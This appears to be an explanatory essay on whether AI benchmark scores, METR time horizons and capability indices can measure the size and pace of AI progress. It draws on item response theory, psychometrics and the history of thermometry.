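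*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) argues that the sizes of gains can be compared only if scores are proportional to the thing one wants to measure, and Vaintrob thinks most benchmark scores are not. A typical benchmark contains a mix of tasks, many of which may be about equally difficult. On FrontierMath's original set of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model could have become much better at mathematics, or it could have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

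Vaintrob would still use such scores to rank models loosely, track milestones and measure how far one group lags behind another, but not to claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Combining benchmarks may not help, because 20 tests that show the same trend could amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

The exceptions fall into three groups. Some measures estimate a real quantity directly, such as METR's time horizons, the profits of an AI agent, or how much faster people work with AI. Games and forecasts have units of their own, such as Elo ratings and Brier scores. Vaintrob is also less concerned about tests whose designers sampled tasks carefully, such as GDPval, which is meant to represent knowledge work.

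One reader defended ordinary test scores because people already use them to sort one another into jobs, and suggested reporting the percentage of humans that a model beats. That percentage has a clear meaning, but it is another rescaling, and it treats every step in rank as equal. Another reader proposed Elo ratings based on which model wins on each benchmark. These ratings ignore the margin of victory, so they need many benchmarks, and the gap between two ratings represents the odds that one model will outscore the other.

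Natural units, such as minutes, are a good reason to trust a statement about the quantity they measure. If time horizons in minutes grow exponentially, the length of task that AI can complete is growing faster and faster. Ability itself may not be accelerating, because it could be proportional to the logarithm of the minutes, which grows at a constant rate.

### A law that holds across questions

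The Rasch model is the simplest form of item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

ln(P/(1−P)) = θ − b,

where P is the probability of a correct answer. A gain of one unit in ability therefore raises the log-odds by one on every question, easy or hard. This is a claim about the world that can turn out to be false, and other scales imply different claims.

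Suppose a model improves from 50% to 75% accuracy on questions of medium difficulty. If its gain is the same on every question, then its odds of answering each one correctly triple if the gain is measured in log-odds, and its error rate on each one halves if the gain is measured in log error.

| Question | Before | After, if odds triple | After, if errors halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 55% |
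| Medium | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Easy | 90% | 96.4% | 95% |

Repeated runs on individual questions could tell these apart, especially on the hard ones. (Equal gains in accuracy would take the easy question to 115%, which rules them out immediately.)

METR's data give the Rasch model some support. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian compared it with a method in which all AIs share a slope, so that a gain in ability shifts the log-odds of success equally on every task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that the shared-slope method predicted unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. Epoch AI's benchmarks, by contrast, need different slopes.

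Even where the law holds for single questions, the log-odds of a total score may not measure ability. Suppose that half of a test's questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50%. If its ability rises to 1, it scores 55%, and its log-odds rise by only 0.2, because it already answered most of the easy questions and still fails most of the hard ones. The conversions in the ImageNet, MMLU and GPQA cases all used total scores.

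The Rasch model also does not require its own unit. Bond and Lang cite an argument by Frederic Lord, a founder of item response theory, that any increasing function of ability fits the answers equally well if the curve changes to match. Ability could be measured as e^θ instead of θ, just as ExpElo could replace Elo in chess. The model is a reason to prefer log-odds only for someone who wants equal gains to add up.

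The unit is also limited to measuring success at answering questions. If one student gets six out of ten on mathematics homework and another gets four, their odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, uses this example to argue that even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not show that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics as the second.

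### Better prediction of later results

Failed predictions can show that a scale assumes the wrong curve, and replacing the curve changes the scale's spacing. According to Lewis, chess ratings moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

The comparison has to use a measure that both sides accept. If one analyst measures errors in minutes and another in log minutes, each may find that their own curve fits better. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by predicting whether an AI would succeed at a task, which doesn't depend on the scale. They used proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. One of these rules depends only on whether a task is longer or shorter than the AI's estimated horizon, so it tests the horizons themselves.

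Predictive accuracy cannot decide between two scales when both express the same forecast. For example, a straight line in log-odds and an exponential curve in odds predict identical scores, so no future result could favour one over the other. Epoch AI's cross-validation could show that an accelerating curve predicts its index best, but not that each point on the index represents the same gain in capability.

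Two scales can also predict almost equally well and still show opposite trends. In the first school survey, Bond and Lang chose the scales on which a vocabulary test taken before age four best predicted reading scores in kindergarten. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, but a gap that had grown by 0.36 standard deviations on the original reading scale shrank by 0.05 on the new one.

### A link to something people value

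Another option is to tie scores to something that matters outside the test, such as working time, wages or money. Nguyen and Fithian give two checks for such a link. The outside quantity must predict how difficult tasks are for AI, and equal steps in it must mean the same thing along the whole scale. Human working time passes the first check on METR's tasks as a whole, but it does poorly on both for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

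Even a good link between test scores and an outcome such as salary leaves open which scale to use for the outcome. Suppose that one student's test score predicts a rise in salary from $20,000 to $40,000, and another's a rise from $100,000 to $120,000. The gains are equal in dollars, but the first is almost four times as large in log dollars. Bond and Lang call the choice between wages and log wages essentially a judgement about welfare. Similarly, an employer counting hours of work saved has a reason to use minutes, while someone interested in proportional growth has a reason to use log minutes.

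Errors in the test can also distort the link. In a follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average education that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale the gap grew rapidly in the early school years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large from the start and roughly constant.

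Lewis considers economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because a dollar of value needs no translation. But they measure AI's effects, which can change differently from its abilities. While METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, its studies of software engineers found effects on their speed ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Even a trend in a meaningful unit may not be safe to extrapolate. A reader who liked revenue as a measure noted that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue has the company earning as much as the rest of the world economy within about three years.

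### Whether general capability has a scale at all

Vaintrob objects to most benchmarks but accepts some measures. Lewis takes the stronger position that general AI capability currently has no interval scale, and that time horizons don't provide one. Lewis argues that a score must measure some trait, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that the trait must correspond to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. A rough correspondence at both steps is enough to rank two models, but comparing the sizes of gains requires both to be almost exact.

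Running speed has a good scale, and that scale comes close to measuring sprinting ability, because a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Faster footballers are also better if all else is equal, but nobody thinks that footballing ability rises in proportion to speed.

People can put some large gaps in order without a unit, so Lewis does not conclude that gaps are meaningless. For example, people can see that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. But such judgements fail for small or unlike gaps and can conflict with the models. Epoch AI's method estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people felt that it was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made the later step seem smaller, or that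 sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the assumed curve produced the sizes of the gaps, so there was no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

Measuring temperature once posed similar problems. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, much as benchmarks have floors and ceilings. Each liquid also expands slightly unevenly, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between. Scientists solved this by improving theories and instruments together over a long period, and Lewis hopes AI research might do the same. Researchers can reset an AI and test it again without tiring it, and prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as computing power increases.

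But the early thermometers agreed much more closely than AI measures do. Their liquids all expanded almost linearly with temperature, whereas a capability index rises linearly and a time horizon grows exponentially. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

One reader replied that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, since someone could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins equals the step from 100 to 1,000. The reader advised listing the outcomes that matter and the things that can be measured, then continually testing whether the measurements predict the outcomes. Engineers work this way, and the method does not require equal units. It suits a question such as whether a model can finish a week-long task, but it cannot show whether capability in general is accelerating.

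Another reader said that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis, but Epoch AI has stated that ten points on its index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which suggests otherwise. A third reader thought that the index and METR's horizons express the same thing in different units. That would explain why the two charts look different, but it would not show which one has the right shape.
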